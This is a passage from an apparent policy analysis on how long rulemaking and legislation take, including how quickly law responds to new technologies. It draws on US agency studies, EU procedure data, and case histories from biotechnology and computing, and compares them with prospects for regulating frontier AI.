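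Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, looked for the slowdown in the records of the US Department of the Interior. They collected all 2,792 notice-and-comment proposals that the department published from 1950 to 1990 and searched for the final rule that followed each one. They chose Interior because its main agencies existed throughout the period, whereas the EPA and the workplace safety regulator date only from 1970. Interior also regulates very different things, including mining, grazing, national parks and endangered species.

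Researchers compared agencies' speeds using the survival curve, a tool from medicine. In a drug trial, the curve shows what share of patients are still alive after a given number of days. In rulemaking, it shows what share of proposals are still waiting for a final rule. The curve starts at 100% and drops whenever an agency finishes a rule, so it falls more steeply for a faster agency. It is usually calculated with the Kaplan-Meier estimate, S(t) = ∏(1 − dᵢ/nᵢ). For each day i up to day t, dᵢ is the number of proposals that became final that day and nᵢ is the number still waiting just before.

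The formula can use cases that drop out of a study halfway. Yackee and Yackee could not do this because agencies often abandon a proposal without announcing it. They left abandoned proposals out, so their curve is simply the share of eventually successful proposals that were still pending.

| | Proposals of 1950–1975 | Proposals of 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Final within 200 days | about 80% | about 40% |
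| Final within one year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Time until 90% were final | about one year | about two years |
| Share of all proposals completed | nearly 89% | nearly 88% |

The first three rows cover only proposals that succeeded. Among all proposals, including those that failed, about 80% of the earlier ones were final within a year, compared with roughly 57% of the later ones.

Yackee and Yackee consider this substantial slowdown weak evidence of a serious problem, because even the later rules did not take very long. Only 17 rules in the whole period took five years or more. McGarity had described one to two years as normal for the Federal Trade Commission in the 1960s, and by that standard the Interior Department was doing fairly well in the 1980s.

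Part of the slowdown came from the Endangered Species Act of 1973, which gave the Fish and Wildlife Service the new job of deciding which species to protect, often on complicated scientific evidence. The agency finished fewer than 60% of these species rules within a year, compared with nearly all of its other rules. This new work cannot fully explain the slowdown, because the department's other large agencies slowed down too.

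Officials also explained their rules at much greater length. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014. In 1959 the Service could respond to all public comments on a rule by stating that it had considered "all relevant matters presented". In 1986 it wrote nearly 6,000 words in response to comments on a rule about signs and structures in Lafayette Park, Washington. Some of the extra time therefore produced fuller explanations, although the word counts cannot show whether the rules were better.

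The Interior Department's average yearly output of both proposals and final rules rose by more than half, contrary to the prediction of fewer rules. The comparison starts in 1955 because Interior had earlier claimed an exemption for public property and seldom used the procedure. The Fish and Wildlife Service's output rose by over 170%, while the Bureau of Indian Affairs made 28% fewer proposals. Yackee and Yackee attribute these differences mostly to what Congress asked of each agency.

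McGarity told Yackee and Yackee that they should have compared the number of rules agencies made in the later period with the number they would have made without the obstacles. Nobody can observe that second number, so Yackee and Yackee looked for indirect evidence in opinion polls. They found no sign that the public wanted much more regulation in the later period than in the earlier one.

### All federal agencies

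Interior could be unusual, but studies of the whole government found similar results. Yackee and Yackee, in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), used data on all federal agencies from 1983 to 2006 and largely failed to find ossification. *In Search of Slowness*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese's review of the study in The Regulatory Review, reports that the analysis covered 14,495 rules that agencies had started since 1988, and that most became final well within two years. O'Connell (2007) built a similar dataset for 1983 to 2003. The Regulatory Review reports that nine of the ten agencies O'Connell examined closely averaged less than two years.

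The 2010 study also found, surprisingly, that rules that the White House reviewed became final sooner than other rules, even after Yackee and Yackee accounted for deadlines, budgets and other differences. Review was associated with extra delay only among the rare rules that had already run into trouble for other reasons. Yackee and Yackee suggest that agencies give more attention to rules that the White House will review. Another possible explanation is that the White House also reviews many drafts before agencies publish the proposals, so any time spent settling disagreements at that stage falls outside the period measured.

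### Pierce's reply

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, objects that the Interior study measured the wrong part of the rulemaking process and looked at the wrong rules. He argues that most of the work is over by the time an agency publishes a proposal. Courts have rejected rules because the proposal did not foreshadow the final version or failed to identify a study the agency relied on. Agencies therefore try to nearly finish a rule before proposing it.

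Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters are among the few researchers who have measured this earlier stage. In their study of 90 EPA rulemakings, an average of four years passed before the proposal, which is where the Interior study starts counting, and one and a half years after it. Pierce applies the same ratio to Interior and concludes that most of its rules really took six to eight years. That is a stretch, because the ratio comes from standards for toxic air pollution, and one of Interior's rules was a 1959 regulation for Zion and Bryce Canyon national parks, which surely did not need five years of preparation.

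Pierce also limits his claim about ossification to the hundred or so rules a year that the White House classes as economically significant, which Pierce (2014) defines as having an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. He accepts that notice and comment works quickly for the uncontroversial majority of the thousands of rules agencies make each year. This is a large concession, because Yackee and Yackee had set out to test a claim about rulemaking in general. They had also checked significant rules separately in their 2010 study and found no extra delay, though again only from the proposal onwards. Pierce's objection still matters for frontier AI, because a federal rule that seriously constrained the leading developers would probably be economically significant.

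Pierce also objects to the choice of periods. He writes that courts were already obstructing rulemaking in the 1960s and early 1970s, and that Supreme Court decisions in 1973 and 1978 removed some of the obstacles. If so, comparing the years before and after 1975 would be worthless. But if rulemaking was already ossified in the early period, it is hard to see why Interior completed 80% of its successful proposals within 200 days.

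Pierce prefers to compare rulemaking before and after 1906, when Congress first imposed procedures on an agency and told courts to review its decisions. He cites the board that Congress created in 1852 to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. No court could review the board's actions, and within five years it had taken the steps needed to cut explosions by 80%. The modern road safety agency took almost twenty years to issue a rule on a single well-known hazard. His comparison uses one success and one failure, and it has the same weakness as Marchant's examples.

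Pierce's better evidence concerns deadlines. There is no agreed standard for how long a rule should take, so he proposes using the dates that Congress writes into statutes. According to a 1985 study, the EPA had met only 17% of the 328 deadlines for rules in the Clean Air Act. An agency can miss a deadline because the deadline was unrealistic, and the percentage does not show how late the rules were. Still, the EPA missed most of the dates Congress set, and a two-year average for all rules does not show this.

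### Workplace safety standards

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, is the best-documented example of a slow agency. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced all 58 significant standards that OSHA completed from 1981 to 2010. GAO started counting when OSHA first publicly indicated that it was working on a standard, so its figures include some of the time that the Interior study missed.

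| Standards completed in | Number | Average from first public sign to final rule | Average from proposal to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 24 | 70 months | 30 months |
| 1990s | 23 | 118 months | 50 months |
| 2000s | 10 | 91 months | 36 months |
| 1981–2010 | 58 | 93 months | 39 months |

Overall, OSHA took an average of seven years and nine months to issue the standards, including about four and a half years before it proposed them. About a quarter took ten years or more, a GAO director told a Senate hearing, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*. The slowest was a standard for scaffolds on building sites, which OSHA began in 1977 and finished in 1996.

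The fastest OSHA standard took only 15 months. It updated the limits on workers' exposure to many substances at once, and a court later struck down the entire standard. This is only one case, but it helps to explain why OSHA is so careful. Courts require OSHA to show that a standard is technically and economically feasible in every industry affected, and they review its evidence more strictly than most agencies'. To collect that evidence, OSHA's staff visit workplaces, generally only where the employer agrees. They can also survey an industry, but designing the survey and getting White House approval for it takes at least a year.

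Officials and outside experts also told GAO that priorities kept shifting, so work on one standard took staff away from others. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the standards, and these took an average of 55 months, about half as long as the rest. At least three of the nine were also exempt from some of the usual procedures, so the timetables may not be the only reason they were faster.

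OSHA's record supports Pierce's claim that important rules can take many years. It gives less support to the idea that rulemaking has steadily slowed, because OSHA took less time to issue rules in the 2000s than in the 1990s, and GAO found no clear trend.

### The EU's ordinary legislative procedure

The EU routinely publishes drafting times for its laws. Under the ordinary legislative procedure, the Parliament adopts a position on the Commission's proposal at first reading. If the Council agrees, the law is adopted. If not, the Council adopts its own version and returns the text to the Parliament for a second reading. A third reading can follow, but they have not needed one since 2013.

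The European Parliament and the Council usually avoid the later stages of the EU's ordinary legislative procedure by negotiating privately with the Commission in meetings called trilogues. They held 973 trilogues between 2019 and 2024 but agreed on 118 laws without any, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) and the Parliament's report on that term.

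That report, the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*, measures the time from the Commission's proposal to the signing of the law. Of the 415 laws in the 2019 to 2024 term, 355 passed at first reading, taking an average of 17 months. The other 60 passed at an early second reading, in which the Parliament approves a Council text that the two have already negotiated. These took an average of 39 months.

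The Parliament used an urgent procedure for measures on Brexit, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, and these laws took an average of 1.7 months. Without them, the overall average rises from 20 months to 24.

The averages also depend on when they are calculated. Quick files close first, so the figures rose gradually as the term went on. The table combines figures from the European Parliament's mid-term report, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) and the final report.

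| Laws completed by | First reading | Early second reading |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | 12 months | 36 months |
| Four and a half years into the term | 15 months | 37 months |
| End of the term, July 2024 | 17 months | 39 months |

Some of the rise occurred because pandemic laws were concentrated early in the term, but even without urgent files, the first-reading average rose from 16 months at mid-term to 20 at the end. Early averages for the current term, which runs until 2029, will probably also be too low. The new Parliament also inherited a backlog. A European Parliament (2024) background note from April 2024 listed 119 unfinished proposals, 48 of them still in a preparatory phase.

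There is little sign that EU lawmaking has slowed. In the 2004 to 2009 term, laws took an average of 15 months if they needed one reading, 31 for two and 44 for three, according to AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour. Weighted by the share of laws that closed at each stage, the overall average was about 20 months, the same as in 2019 to 2024. In the 2014 to 2019 term, first-reading files took 18 months and second-reading files 39, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. First readings have become slower, but more laws now finish at that stage. The 2019 to 2024 average would be somewhat longer without that term's urgent files.

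### The fastest and slowest EU laws

The regulations that created the EU's digital COVID certificate took three months, even though the Parliament amended them and negotiated with the Council. The fastest law of the 2004 to 2009 term took 1.8 months, while AK Europa puts the longest case at 13 years. The Council spent ten years blocking a directive on the number of women on company boards before agreeing to it in 2022.

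A 2016 Commission proposal on social security for people who move between member states has done worse. Negotiators reached provisional deals in 2019 and 2021, but could not get enough member states to support either of them. The file was still open when the term ended in 2024, so it does not appear in the average. It will count as a very slow law only if it passes.

The procedure was the same in all of these cases, so the differences must come mostly from politics and subject matter. In *Time is of the essence*, Kirpsza (2022) used survival analysis to study what affected how quickly 599 controversial EU laws passed from 1999 to 2009. Laws passed faster when they were urgent, when negotiations took place before a European election, and when the Parliament and the Council traded concessions within a single proposal. They took longer when a deal tied several proposals together or when the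 Parliament's lead negotiator and the government speaking for the Council were far apart ideologically.

Earlier studies summarised by Kirpsza found that disagreement among member states slows a law down and that majority voting in the Council speeds it up. Complex laws and laws on new subjects take significantly longer than others. Researchers disagree about whether a heavier workload or the admission of new member states makes any difference.

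Given these findings, the AI Act was unlikely to pass quickly. It was complex and largely new, and more than four parliamentary committees gave opinions on it in addition to the lead committees. It took a little over three years from proposal to signature, close to the average for a law that needs a second reading.

### Rules that the averages miss

An agency can keep its completion rate high by proposing only rules it expects to finish. Interior completed 88% of its later proposals, which may mean that the procedure was manageable or that officials had learned to avoid controversial proposals. Yackee and Yackee could not test which explanation was right, because rules that were never proposed do not appear in the Federal Register.

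The average excludes standards that OSHA had not finished. When GAO reported in 2012, OSHA had been working on a standard for silica dust since 1997 and one for beryllium since 2000. OSHA can also issue emergency standards for urgent hazards, but it had not done so since 1983 because it found the legal test too hard to meet. There are therefore no drafting times to measure for emergency standards in that period.

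Limited evidence mostly contradicts McGarity's prediction that agencies avoiding formal rules would issue guidance instead. Connor Raso found only about eight significant guidance documents for every hundred binding rules at five agencies between 1996 and 2006. Yackee and Yackee interviewed eleven Interior Department officials, none of whom saw guidance as a useful substitute, mainly because courts defer to it less.

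Drafting times also don't measure how long rules go without revision. In the early 1970s Congress let OSHA adopt existing industry standards without the usual procedure. OSHA did so quickly, so statistics on drafting time would record these standards as fast. Hundreds of OSHA's requirements still refer to or draw on about 200 of the industry standards. Some forty years later, the vast majority had not changed, despite what GAO calls significant advances in technology and machinery. OSHA has no legal duty to review its standards periodically, unlike the EPA, which must do so for certain pollutants under the Clean Air Act. *Dynamic Rulemaking* describes reformers who argue that agencies in general have little incentive to reopen a rule they have already worked hard to make.

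None of these datasets separates rules about new technology from other rules, so they cannot show whether such rules take longer. There are some reasons to expect that they do. Endangered species rules were slow partly because they depended on difficult science, and EU laws on new subjects take longer than others. Access to information also seems to matter. Mine safety officials told GAO that their rulemaking benefits from inspectors who visit every mine at least twice a year, whereas OSHA has to make time-consuming site visits to learn about each hazard. A regulator of frontier AI would probably start in OSHA's position, unless the law gave its staff access to the models.

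## Case histories from biotechnology

Evidence on how quickly rules follow new technologies comes mainly from case histories. Some of the best documented are from biotechnology, and the delays in them vary widely. Scientists restricted their own genetic engineering experiments within a year of the first published success. The EU took almost eight years to change its rules on gene-edited plants after a court settled what they meant.

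### Recombinant DNA

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources, usually so that a living cell will copy it. In November 1973, Cohen, Chang and colleagues published a basic method for doing this in *Construction of Biologically Functional Bacterial Plasmids In Vitro*. They cut up small pieces of bacterial DNA called plasmids, joined fragments from different plasmids, and showed that the resulting plasmids worked inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

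Other scientists were worried before the paper appeared. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that the biochemist Paul Berg had put off an experiment because a colleague feared that genes from a tumour virus could get into *E. coli* and infect laboratory workers. In June 1973, participants at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks.

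The academy turned to Berg, who published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* with ten colleagues on 26 July 1974. The letter asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories, two of whom had co-written the 1973 paper, admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine all of them observed the moratorium.

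The voluntary moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted until a meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24 to 27 February 1975. The *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, with 83 from American institutions, 51 from foreign ones and 21 from the news media. In a show of hands, the overwhelming majority agreed that most experiments could go ahead if the precautions matched the risk. The techniques had no practical application yet, as the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted, so nobody had a product to protect.

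The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines. NIH (1976) announced them on 23 June 1976, effective the same day, and described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They banned some experiments, including any deliberate release of engineered organisms into the environment. For the rest, they set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers on exit. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria, of which only about one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. NIH moved so fast that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare released its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines. Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) in September, more than two months after the guidelines took effect.

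The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA fall between hard and soft law. A university that ignored them could lose its NIH funding, but they did not bind companies without federal grants. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that other federal agencies imposed the guidelines on their own grantees and that most companies complied voluntarily.

Congress tried to close this gap. Four committees held long hearings in 1977, and members proposed everything from laboratory licences to a total moratorium, but none of the bills reached the floor of either house. A 1980 bill would only have required researchers not covered by the guidelines to notify the government of their work, and Congress did not act on it. That same year, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that inventors could patent engineered organisms. The Court therefore settled who could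 own these organisms before Congress had passed any law on their safety, which fits the critics' point that ownership law often comes first.

| Response | Date | Time since November 1973 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium letter | 26 July 1974 | 8 months | Voluntary |
| NIH guidelines | 23 June 1976 | 2 years 7 months | Condition of federal funding |
| British notification rules | 1 August 1978 | 4 years 9 months | Binding |
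| US Coordinated Framework | 26 June 1986 | 12 years 7 months | Policy on applying existing statutes |
| EU directives adopted | 23 April 1990 | 16 years 5 months | Binding on member states |
| Deadline for national laws under the directives | October 1991 | 17 years 11 months | Binding on laboratories and companies |

Soft law came well before binding law, but the British entry shows that binding law could arrive within a decade. Parliament had passed a general Health and Safety at Work Act in 1974, so ministers could make rules for genetic laboratories without a new statute. In Hansard (1978), a minister blamed extensive consultation for how long the rules had taken. The rules were narrow, requiring laboratories to notify the authorities of planned work, and they remained in place until *The Genetic Manipulation Regulations 1989* replaced them in November of that year.

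The United States also chose to rely on old statutes. A White House working group formed in spring 1984 asked whether existing laws on food, drugs, pesticides and plant pests could cover engineered products. The Office of Science and Technology Policy concluded in its *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986) that they mostly could. It gave two reasons for not seeking a new law: existing statutes would protect the public sooner, and no single statute seemed able to cover such different products. An engineered drug therefore went to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and an engineered microbe for killing insects went to the EPA.

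Congress has not passed a general safety statute for genetic engineering in the 53 years since the first experiments, although it did pass a labelling law for engineered food in 2016. Whether this counts as a lag depends on whether one thinks a safety statute was needed. The government decided that it wasn't. Engineered insulin, the first major medical product, went on sale in the 1980s only after the FDA had approved it like any other drug.

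The EU chose a dedicated law for genetically engineered organisms. EU Monitor's *Deliberate release to the environment of genetically modified organisms* dates the Commission's proposal to 4 May 1988, so drafting took just under two years. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) prohibited anyone from releasing an engineered organism without written consent from a national authority. The authority had 90 days to answer but could pause that period while it waited for more information. A companion directive covered work in laboratories and factories. The directives came more than 16 years after the first experiments, but four years before the first engineered whole food, the Flavr Savr tomato, reached American shops in 1994.

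### What early control missed

The NIH guidelines turned out to be too strict, and NIH relaxed them quickly. It issued a looser version in December 1978, lowered the containment levels twice in 1980, and in July 1981 exempted work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of all studies used. The director could make each change after publishing the proposal and discussing it at an open committee meeting. If Congress had written the original containment levels into a statute in 1977, loosening them would probably have taken much longer. This makes Collingridge's dilemma somewhat less serious, since rules made in ignorance do less damage when they are easy to correct.

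The Asilomar scientists also regulated the risk they understood best, a laboratory accident. Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut point out in Issues in Science and Technology that the meeting excluded biosecurity and ethics, and did not take up the deliberate release of engineered organisms because the participants felt unable to assess it. Release became the main controversy once companies wanted to plant engineered crops, and American activists had to sue before agencies prepared the environmental reviews that existing law required. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy "in private". The response of 1974 to 1976 looks excellent when judged by its speed, but it dealt with only one of the problems that genetic engineering raised.

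### In vitro fertilisation in Britain

Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in Oldham on 25 July 1978. The British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982. In July 1984 the committee recommended a licensing authority for clinics and a ban on keeping embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament enacted both in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, which became law on 1 November 1990, and the licensing system started on 1 August 1991.

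The enactment lag was therefore 12 years and three months, and the application lag was nine months. Parliament needed only about a year to pass the bill. More than six years passed between the Warnock report and the Act, although ministers had a detailed proposal throughout.

Legislation on embryo research was delayed because MPs disagreed about it. In February 1985 the Commons voted by 238 to 66 in favour of a private member's bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned research on embryos. Opponents of the bill used up the time available for it, and it failed. Supporters of research then organised, and in April 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow it within the 14-day limit. MPs changed their minds during part of the delay, and if Parliament had legislated in 1985, it might well have passed a very different law.

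Soft law filled some of the gap here too. In 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary licensing body, which inspected clinics and applied the 14-day limit without legal powers. The Australian state of Victoria had passed a statute on IVF in 1984. Both jurisdictions faced the same technology, so the difference between them must come from politics and institutions, as with the early aeroplane.

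### Genetic discrimination in the United States

By the mid-1990s researchers had found genes that greatly raise the risk of particular diseases, including breast cancer. Patients feared that insurers or employers would use test results against them. Members of Congress introduced the first bills to prohibit this in 1995, and President George W. Bush signed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act on 21 May 2008. The rules for employers took effect on 21 November 2009.

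The law passed more than 12 years after the bills of 1995, but those bills expired with that Congress, and members had to reintroduce the proposal in each new one. The version that passed dates from January 2007, which makes its drafting time 16 months. A database of successful bills would record the 16 months, but the 12 years are a better guide to how long people waited for the law.

The Senate unanimously passed versions of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act in 2003 and 2005, but business groups objected to the new lawsuits it would allow, and the House leadership did not bring either version to a vote. After the House changed hands in the 2006 elections, it passed the bill by 420 to 3. Political opposition delayed the bill, not the technology, so this kind of delay is weak evidence of whether legislators can understand a new technology in time.

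The law offered some protection before the 2008 Act. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 stopped group health plans from treating a genetic test result, by itself, as a pre-existing condition. In 2001 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued a railway company under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 for secretly testing the blood of workers with wrist injuries, and the company settled. The 2008 Act still does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance.

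### Genome editing in people

In June 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen place. It made precise changes to an organism's genes much cheaper and easier. In March 2015 a group of biologists that included Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser of Asilomar, proposed a worldwide moratorium on inheritable edits to the human genome.

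This time the moratorium failed. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally, under a law that did not mention genome editing. On 26 December 2020 China's legislature made it a crime to implant an edited human embryo, effective 1 March 2021. The enactment lag was eight and a half years from the invention of CRISPR and 25 months from the announcement of the births.

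Two other countries had acted earlier. In December 2015 the US Congress barred the FDA from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. The ban is part of a spending law that Congress has to renew. Britain's 1990 Act had forbidden fertility clinics to alter an embryo's genes during treatment more than two decades before CRISPR. Its drafters did not need to foresee the method because they banned the result. Bennett Moses's doubt that legislators can provide for what nobody has imagined applies less to such a ban, since people had imagined genetically altered babies long before anyone could make one.

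### Genome editing in plants

The EU's law on engineered organisms depended much more on the method used to make them. A 2001 directive, which replaced one from 1990, covered organisms whose genetic material had been altered in a way that does not occur naturally. It exempted older forms of mutagenesis, which changes an organism's DNA without inserting foreign DNA, if they had a long safety record. Breeders hoped the exemption would also cover CRISPR.

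A French farmers' union, Confédération paysanne, and eight other associations argued that it did not. On 25 July 2018 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, agreed. Its *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018) explains that the judges thought the new techniques might carry risks similar to those of inserting foreign genes, and would produce new varieties far faster than older techniques did. Stefan Jansson, a Swedish plant scientist who was growing an edited cabbage, remarked that the same plant had become a genetically modified organism overnight.

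A strict, binding rule had therefore covered edited plants since before CRISPR existed, so there was no gap in the law. The ruling ended six years of uncertainty about that rule. Critics then complained that the rules were too broad, because they treated a small edit that ordinary breeding could have produced like a gene from another species. The dates for correcting this, most of them from the European Commission, are as follows.

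| Stage | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the existing rule | June 2012 (CRISPR) | 25 July 2018 (ruling) | 6 years 1 month |
| Preparation | 25 July 2018 | 5 July 2023 (proposal) | 4 years 11 months |
| Drafting time | 5 July 2023 | 17 June 2026 (adoption) | 2 years 11 months |
| Application lag | 17 June 2026 | 17 July 2028 | 2 years 1 month |

The revision lag, counted from CRISPR to adoption, was 14 years. The legislative procedure took 35 months, slightly less than the 39-month average for recent EU laws that needed a second reading. The longest delay after the ruling came before the proposal, while the Council waited for a Commission study and the Commission then consulted the public and assessed the options. The longest delay for the American workplace standards also came before the proposal.

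The new regulation divides edited plants into two categories. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes category 1 as plants with a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. These plants are exempt from most of the old rules, but their seed bags must carry a label and organic farmers may not use the plants. Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes and all plants edited for herbicide tolerance, the trait that had worried the French associations. These plants still need a risk assessment and an authorisation. The regulation has been in force since 16 July 2026, but the old rules continue to apply to every edited plant until July 2028. The regulation does not cover farm animals or microorganisms (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in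 Agriculture in the EU*, 2026).

### The salmon that waited for approval

The AquAdvantage salmon is the clearest American example of what breeders see as regulatory delay. Canadian researchers created it in 1989 by giving Atlantic salmon a growth hormone gene from the Chinook salmon and a stretch of DNA from another fish that keeps the gene active all year. The fish reaches market size in roughly half the usual time.

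The fish's owner, a company now called AquaBounty, opened a file with the FDA in 1995. No statute dealt with engineered animals. In line with the Coordinated Framework, the agency treated the inserted DNA as an animal drug, which requires approval before sale. It did not publish guidance on how this would work until 2009. FDA scientists concluded in 2010 that the fish was safe to eat, and the agency approved it on 19 November 2015.

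The FDA approved the salmon 26 years after the first fish was produced, 20 years after the file was opened and five years after the finding on food safety. Even then Americans could not buy it, because Congress told the FDA to block imports until it had settled the labelling, and the block lasted until March 2019. In 2020 a federal court held that the agency had approved the salmon without properly analysing what would happen if the fish escaped and bred.

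The Coordinated Framework had said that using old statutes would give companies certainty sooner. That was true for insulin, because the drug laws fitted it well. For the salmon, the old statute let the FDA refuse approval but gave the company no clear way to obtain it. The White House did not order agencies to update the Framework until July 2015, 29 years after its publication, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Clarifying Current Roles and Responsibilities Described in the Coordinated Framework*.

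### The conditions for early control, and frontier AI

People who want early rules for AI often cite Asilomar as a precedent. It worked partly because few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and several of the leading scientists signed the letter themselves. Frontier AI is similar at the training stage, since only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models. The resemblance weakens after training, because anyone can copy a model once its developer has published its weights (the numbers that make it work), and less capable developers tend to catch up within a year or so. CRISPR shows that restraint is harder to maintain once a technique spreads. Some of the same scientists called for similar restraint in 2015, but it failed because one researcher ignored the call.

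Public funding mattered at least as much. NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw the money, which made its guidelines effective without a statute. Governments have no comparable leverage over frontier AI, because private investors and customers pay for most of it. Government contracts give them some influence, but a company can turn down a contract more easily than a university biologist could give up NIH grants. In this respect, AI companies resemble the biotechnology firms of 1980, which followed the guidelines voluntarily and which Congress never required to do so.

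The moratorium also required little sacrifice. It covered two types of experiment for seven months, and researchers who waited risked losing a discovery to a rival, but not sales. AI companies already sell their models, so a developer that pauses alone gives up revenue and may lose customers to competitors. Voluntary restraint is still possible, but Asilomar is weak evidence that it would hold under that pressure.

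Containment may be the hardest part to transfer to AI. The guidelines could require sealed rooms and weakened bacteria because the danger was that an organism would escape, and NIH could relax the rules as years of research passed without harm. AI developers have borrowed the idea. Anthropic, for example, modelled the safety levels in its 2023 policy on those for biological laboratories. But companies deliberately release most of their models to the public, so the models are less like laboratory bacteria than like engineered crops, which Asilomar did not cover.

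## Case histories from computing, the internet and social media

Anyone may release most kinds of software without asking permission, so laws have often lagged behind computing products but rarely delayed their release. Germany passed a law on illegal posts more than 13 years after Facebook's launch in 2004, and Australia set a minimum age for social media almost 21 years after the launch. But the US Congress protected websites from libel claims less than nine months after a court ruling that alarmed them, and the US stock market regulator responded to a market crash in five weeks.

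### Computer intrusion

Hobbyists broke into the telephone network before most people had access to a computer. In the 1960s they learned to imitate the tones that controlled long-distance calls, and built "blue boxes" that made the calls free. Computer break-ins are about as old. In 1962 Allan Scherr, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, printed out the password file of a shared computer to get more time on it.

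Florida passed the first American computer crime law in 1978, after employees of a dog track used its computer to print fake winning tickets. A 1977 federal bill on computer crime failed. In the summer of 1983, Milwaukee teenagers who called themselves the 414s broke into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Federal prosecutors had no statute on computer intrusion, and two members pleaded guilty to making harassing telephone calls. President Reagan signed the first federal computer crime statute on 12 October 1984. It was narrow, and Congress replaced most of it with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act two years later.

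The 1984 statute came 22 years after Scherr's printout, seven years after the first federal bill and about 14 months after the 414s. If the lag is measured from mass adoption, defined as a computer in a tenth of homes, there was none, because the Census Bureau found computers in only 8.2% of American households in 1984.

The telephone hackers had always been subject to the law too. Congress made wire fraud a federal crime in 1952, and a court convicted the best-known of them, John Draper, in 1972. Prosecutions still remained rare until Operation Sundevil, a series of Secret Service raids in 1990. People often attribute this to a lack of both laws and police expertise. By 1990 the lack of expertise was probably the larger problem, since Congress had passed a computer crime statute in 1984.

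### The American internet laws of 1996 and 1998

Tim Berners-Lee announced the World Wide Web to the public in August 1991, and by mid-1995 about 14% of American adults were online. That May a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's libel because it moderated its message boards. Another court had cleared a service that did not moderate, so companies seemed safer if they left everything up. Five weeks after the Prodigy ruling, two congressmen, Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, introduced a bill to reverse it. The bill became law on 8 February 1996 as section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects platforms from most liability for what their users post.

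The Digital Millennium Copyright Act became law on 28 October 1998, 15 months after its sponsor introduced it. It spares a website from damages for its users' copyright infringements if the site removes the material once the copyright owner complains. The Act also bans tools for breaking digital locks, a ban the film and music industries had wanted.

Of these laws, only the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act mainly restrained the new companies. In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission reported that 89% of the children's websites it surveyed collected personal information, while fewer than one in ten gave parents any control. A bill followed in July and became law in October. From April 2000, websites had to get a parent's consent before collecting data from children under 13.

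These are short lags for new technology, and the first two laws gave the industry something it wanted. The same thing happened later with robots that deliver parcels along pavements. Chander (2017), in *Future-Proofing Law*, recounts how five American states passed laws permitting them in 2017, after lobbying by a single manufacturer, Starship Technologies. Its robot weighed about 40 pounds, and a Wisconsin legislator apparently doubled that to set the state's 80-pound limit, which shut out a competitor's heavier machine. Legislatures can evidently act fast on an unfamiliar technology when an organised company brings them a draft and few people object.

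Section 230 also shows how an early law can make later change harder. Its protection made it much easier to run a business on other people's posts, and those businesses then had a great deal to lose from any change. Congress did not narrow the protection until 2018, when it made an exception for sex trafficking.

### Personal data in the EU

The EU already had a data protection law when social networks appeared. Its 1995 directive applied to any company that handled personal information, so the delay before the General Data Protection Regulation replaced it was a revision lag. The Commission proposed the regulation on 25 January 2012, and Members of the European Parliament tabled nearly 4,000 amendments. It became law on 27 April 2016, after 51 months, a year longer than the average for EU laws that need a second reading. Companies had until 25 May 2018 to comply.

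Meanwhile, judges updated the old directive by interpreting it. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that it gave people the right to have search engines remove outdated personal information, two years before the new regulation spelled out a right to erasure.

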